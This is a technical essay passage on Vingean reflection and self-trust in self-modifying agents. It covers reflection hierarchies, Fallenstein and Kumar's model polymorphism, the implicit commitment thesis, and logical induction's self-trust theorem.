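An agent that has to justify every decision by proof must also justify setting up the gate. That requires proving that whatever the gate lets through will be safe, which is line 3 again. Doing nothing doesn't avoid this in Fallenstein and Soares's framework, where an agent that does nothing counts as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent. Human designers can install a gate because they already rely on its logic and don't demand a proof from themselves. Checking on arrival is therefore a good solution for people supervising a system, but it doesn't explain how the system itself could approve the arrangement.

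### Five universes and five approvals

If approval in advance is unavoidable, then self-trust must include trust in the conclusions of proofs, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hold, and also Fallenstein and Soares. The agent then has to rely on the soundness of its successor's theory, or only on that theory's consistency if the goal is that something never happens. T can't prove its own soundness or consistency, but a stronger theory can prove them for a weaker one.

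Suppose A₅ reasons in a type theory with five universes, and one additional universe is enough to prove the reflection principle for the theory below. A₅ can then approve a successor A₄ with four universes. It doesn't have to consider A₄'s successors separately, because A₄ must prove in its own theory that handing over to A₃ leads to G before doing so, and A₅ has already established that such theorems are true. A₄ approves A₃ in the same way, and after five approvals the sequence reaches A₀, which can't approve anyone by this method. If each step takes two additional universes, the sequence is A₅, A₃, A₁, with two approvals.

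A₄ can't bring back the fifth universe either. The theory with five universes contains the one with four, so if A₄ could prove the larger theory consistent, it could also prove its own theory consistent.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the same chain with ZFC at the bottom. Each theory adds the reflection principle for the one below it, so an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times. Starting higher only delays the point at which it can no longer rewrite itself. An agent that has a thousand levels and rewrites itself once a day runs out of levels in less than three years, even if most of the rewrites are trivial. Its successors also become weaker reasoners, and may have to refuse safe actions that their predecessors could have justified.

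Adding infinitely many levels doesn't allow an endless chain of successors. Let T_ω combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent with T_ω can approve a successor at any finite level, such as level one million, but each later successor must be at a lower level than the one before. One can extend this construction beyond ω with larger ordinals, as Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman did in their studies of theories extended by reflection. This gives an agent more freedom in choosing the length of the chain, but the chain still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

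If the goals are all $\Pi_1$ statements, however, an agent could justify an unlimited number of rewrites. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each one proves the $\Pi_1$ instances of reflection for the next. No theory in the sequence proves these instances for itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Each proves the next consistent, so in this sense the theories become weaker forever. An earlier construction of this kind, Marcello's Waterfall, was vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. According to the forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, it allowed an agent to put off its goal forever because it believed its future self would satisfy it. The post adds that a modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids this.

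The strongest objection to locating self-trust at the soundness layer is that real agents don't act only on proofs in one fixed theory. Fallenstein and Soares accept this point but defend the proof-based model as the best available formal account of abstract reasoning about a successor. They also think self-improving AI systems will probably use some form of formal logic when they need very high confidence in a property of a future version's code.

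They also apply the argument to Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. To prove this, the machine must estimate how well it would do if it carried on. It can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory could lead it to accept any action, even the best one, by luck. The machine therefore can't rule out that carrying on would do at least as well as rewriting, so it can't prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

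### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar looked for a way to keep the same theory and the same approval rule in every generation. They worked in HOL4 and built on *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, in which Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved that the rules of higher-order logic (HOL) are sound. That proof assumes a model of set theory. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Fallenstein and Kumar showed that such a model exists if a simpler axiom holds. Their axiom provides a type whose size is an inaccessible cardinal.

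Soundness guarantees that a provable formula is true in every model. But in a model, 3 < 4 is a statement about sets that represent 3 and 4, so soundness alone doesn't show that the original statement is true. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore build a model that contains faithful copies of HOL4's own numbers, lists and other types. Their program, about 1,800 lines of ML, then proves for a given formula that the statement about the copies holds exactly when the original does. The result is □φ → φ for any formula φ that doesn't mention the large type used to build the model. If φ is false, this establishes that φ has no proof.

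A person who uses this theorem can rely on the large-cardinal assumption, but the proof of φ can't use it. Trusting proofs that assume n nested inaccessible cardinals requires assuming n + 1, so the same descending chain appears with cardinals in place of universes.

Model polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced under the name parametric polymorphism, makes the number of cardinals a variable. Write C(t) for the statement that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals large enough for the construction. Write Safe(t, v) for the statement that system v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. A system accepts v as its replacement only if v comes with a proof in HOL that

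for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection theorem states that if this is provable, then

for every t, C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

The reflection theorem requires one more cardinal than the proof did. The designers of an initial system v₀ want to prove the first formula for v₀. For t = 0, they only need to check that v₀ behaves safely before any update. For t + 1 updates, they assume C(t + 1) and need to show that every replacement v that v₀ accepts is safe for the remaining t updates. Since v₀ accepts v only with the required proof, the reflection theorem gives Safe(t, v). This step uses one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to cover.

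With three updates, for example, v₀ needs three cardinals, its replacement needs two for the remaining two updates, the next version needs one, and the last needs none. The first replacement can use the same argument to approve its own successors. Neither the theory nor the approval rule has to become weaker, because each version proves the formula for all t rather than for a particular number of cardinals.

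The designers need the assumption C(t) again at the end. They have proved that v₀ is safe for t updates if C(t) holds, so to conclude that it is safe for any number of updates, they must believe C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that in ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, one can construct a model of HOL in which this is true, and that set theorists often assume such a cardinal exists. A Mahlo cardinal is inaccessible and has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. No version of the system proves C(t) for every t, so someone outside the system has to accept it.

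Safe also prevents procrastination. It specifies a definite number of updates, so an agent can't leave the task to its successors indefinitely. If Safe(t, v) means that v or a later version presses the button within t updates, then Safe(0, v₀) requires v₀ to press it before any update. However, the scheme doesn't cover goals for which no limit on the number of updates is acceptable.

Model polymorphism allows more than the conservative-extension rule in Amin's example or Milawa's rule, which requires a new checker to accept only what the old one could already prove. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that a future prover could require only that whatever the new checker accepts is true, so a later version might prove more than its predecessor. By 2015 they had built the tools for proving the reflection theorems but had not yet applied them to an actual self-modifying system.

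### Accepting a theory without proving it sound

Every solution so far asks someone to accept a principle that T doesn't prove. Philosophers of logic debate whether this principle is a new assumption or something that a person who accepts T already believes implicitly. Feferman's work on reflection inspired the second view, called the implicit commitment thesis, which holds that anyone who accepts the axioms and rules of T is thereby committed to T's reflection principle.

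This view is persuasive. Suppose someone asserts every theorem of Peano arithmetic as soon as she sees its proof, but adds that a sentence might be provable in Peano arithmetic and still false. It is hard to understand what she means, since she would assert that very sentence if shown the proof. In *A Theory of Implicit Commitment* (2022), Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai set out axioms for what accepting a theory minimally involves. They derive the uniform reflection principle, which covers statements about all numbers at once, from these axioms, and argue that justified belief in a theory's axioms carries over to this principle. If they are right, an agent that accepts T needs no proof of line 3, because it can adopt the line on the same grounds as T's axioms.

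In *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015), Walter Dean disputes that the thesis holds for every theory. One of his cases is a finitist, who accepts only reasoning about finite objects and definite computations. On a well-known analysis, a finitist accepts primitive recursive arithmetic and nothing stronger. Adding the uniform reflection principle to that theory gives full Peano arithmetic, which goes beyond finitism, so the finitist seems to have a coherent reason to accept the theory and reject the commitment. In *The Epistemic Lightness of Truth* (2017), Cezary Cieśliński treats the step to reflection as a matter of what a person who accepts the theory has reason to believe, so the reflection principle doesn't have to follow from the theory by logic alone.

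Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't let an agent approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Suppose A accepts T and therefore adopts T's reflection principle, which gives the new theory T′. A can now approve B as long as B stays with T. But if accepting T commits A to T′, it commits B to T′ as well. Once B adopts T′, A needs the reflection principle for T′, which gives T″, and B can then adopt T″ too. The chain of theories now ascends instead of descending, and A is always one step short of the theory it needs to approve B.

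The thesis also doesn't protect against a bad theory. An agent that accepts Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent would be just as committed to its theory's reflection principle, and would derive a contradiction by adopting it. The thesis also doesn't justify everything that Fallenstein and Kumar assume. The reflection principle for HOL is much weaker than the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, so someone could be committed to the reflection principle without having any reason to believe that such a cardinal exists. The thesis does give a reason to regard reflection as part of the trust we already place in T, which is probably how most mathematicians regard it.

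### Self-trust as probability

All these approaches treat trust as all or nothing, because a proof either establishes a statement or doesn't. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, instead describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, where Pₙ(φ) is the probability of φ on day n. The main requirement is that if these probabilities are used as the prices of bets, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

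Their self-trust theorem compares the reasoner's probabilities today with those on a later day f(n). Take a sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can list efficiently, and a threshold pₙ for each, which may depend on the reasoner's current probabilities. Let Hₙ record whether the later probability is high. It is 0 if the later probability of φₙ is at most pₙ, and it rises to 1 over a narrow band just above pₙ. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ for the reasoner's expectation on day n. The theorem states that

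Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Hₙ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Hₙ],

where ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose p is 0.9 and the reasoner expects H to be 0.5. It must then assign a probability of at least about 0.45 to "φ is true and my later probability is high". Dividing by 0.5 gives a probability of at least about 0.9 for φ, given that the later probability is high. The reasoner thus defers to its later self without needing to predict what that self will conclude.

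The band around the threshold is necessary because some sentences refer to their own probabilities. Let φ be the sentence "φ's later probability is at most 0.9." If that probability exceeds 0.9, φ is false, so with a sharp threshold the reasoner would have to distrust its later self about φ.

This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, since the reasoner never becomes certain of the reflection principle. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, the reasoner becomes nearly certain as n grows that T has no proof of a contradiction in fewer than f(n) symbols. But the probability it assigns to T being consistent stays below 1, even in the limit.

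For the agent at the dam, the theorem's weakness is that it describes only the long run and doesn't specify a day from which the error will be small enough. If the reasoner expects H to be only 0.001, an error of 0.01 makes the inequality uninformative, so the theorem is of little use in rare situations, such as an unusual flood. It also compares a reasoner only with later stages of the same process, so a successor with a different design would need a separate argument. Connecting the successor's probabilities with good actions would require another.

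Abram Demski and colleagues have been working on the connection with actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Stuart Armstrong had observed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but hadn't proved that such agents would tile. The paper sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several that use updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

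An apparent follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes an earlier assumption about how well the agent knows which action its later self will judge best. If this knowledge is off by at most ε, so is the conclusion. The agent may still prefer to modify itself, but for an expected gain of at most ε. Removing this incentive requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and to do so for all the modifications under consideration at once, because each one changes what the agent will observe next.
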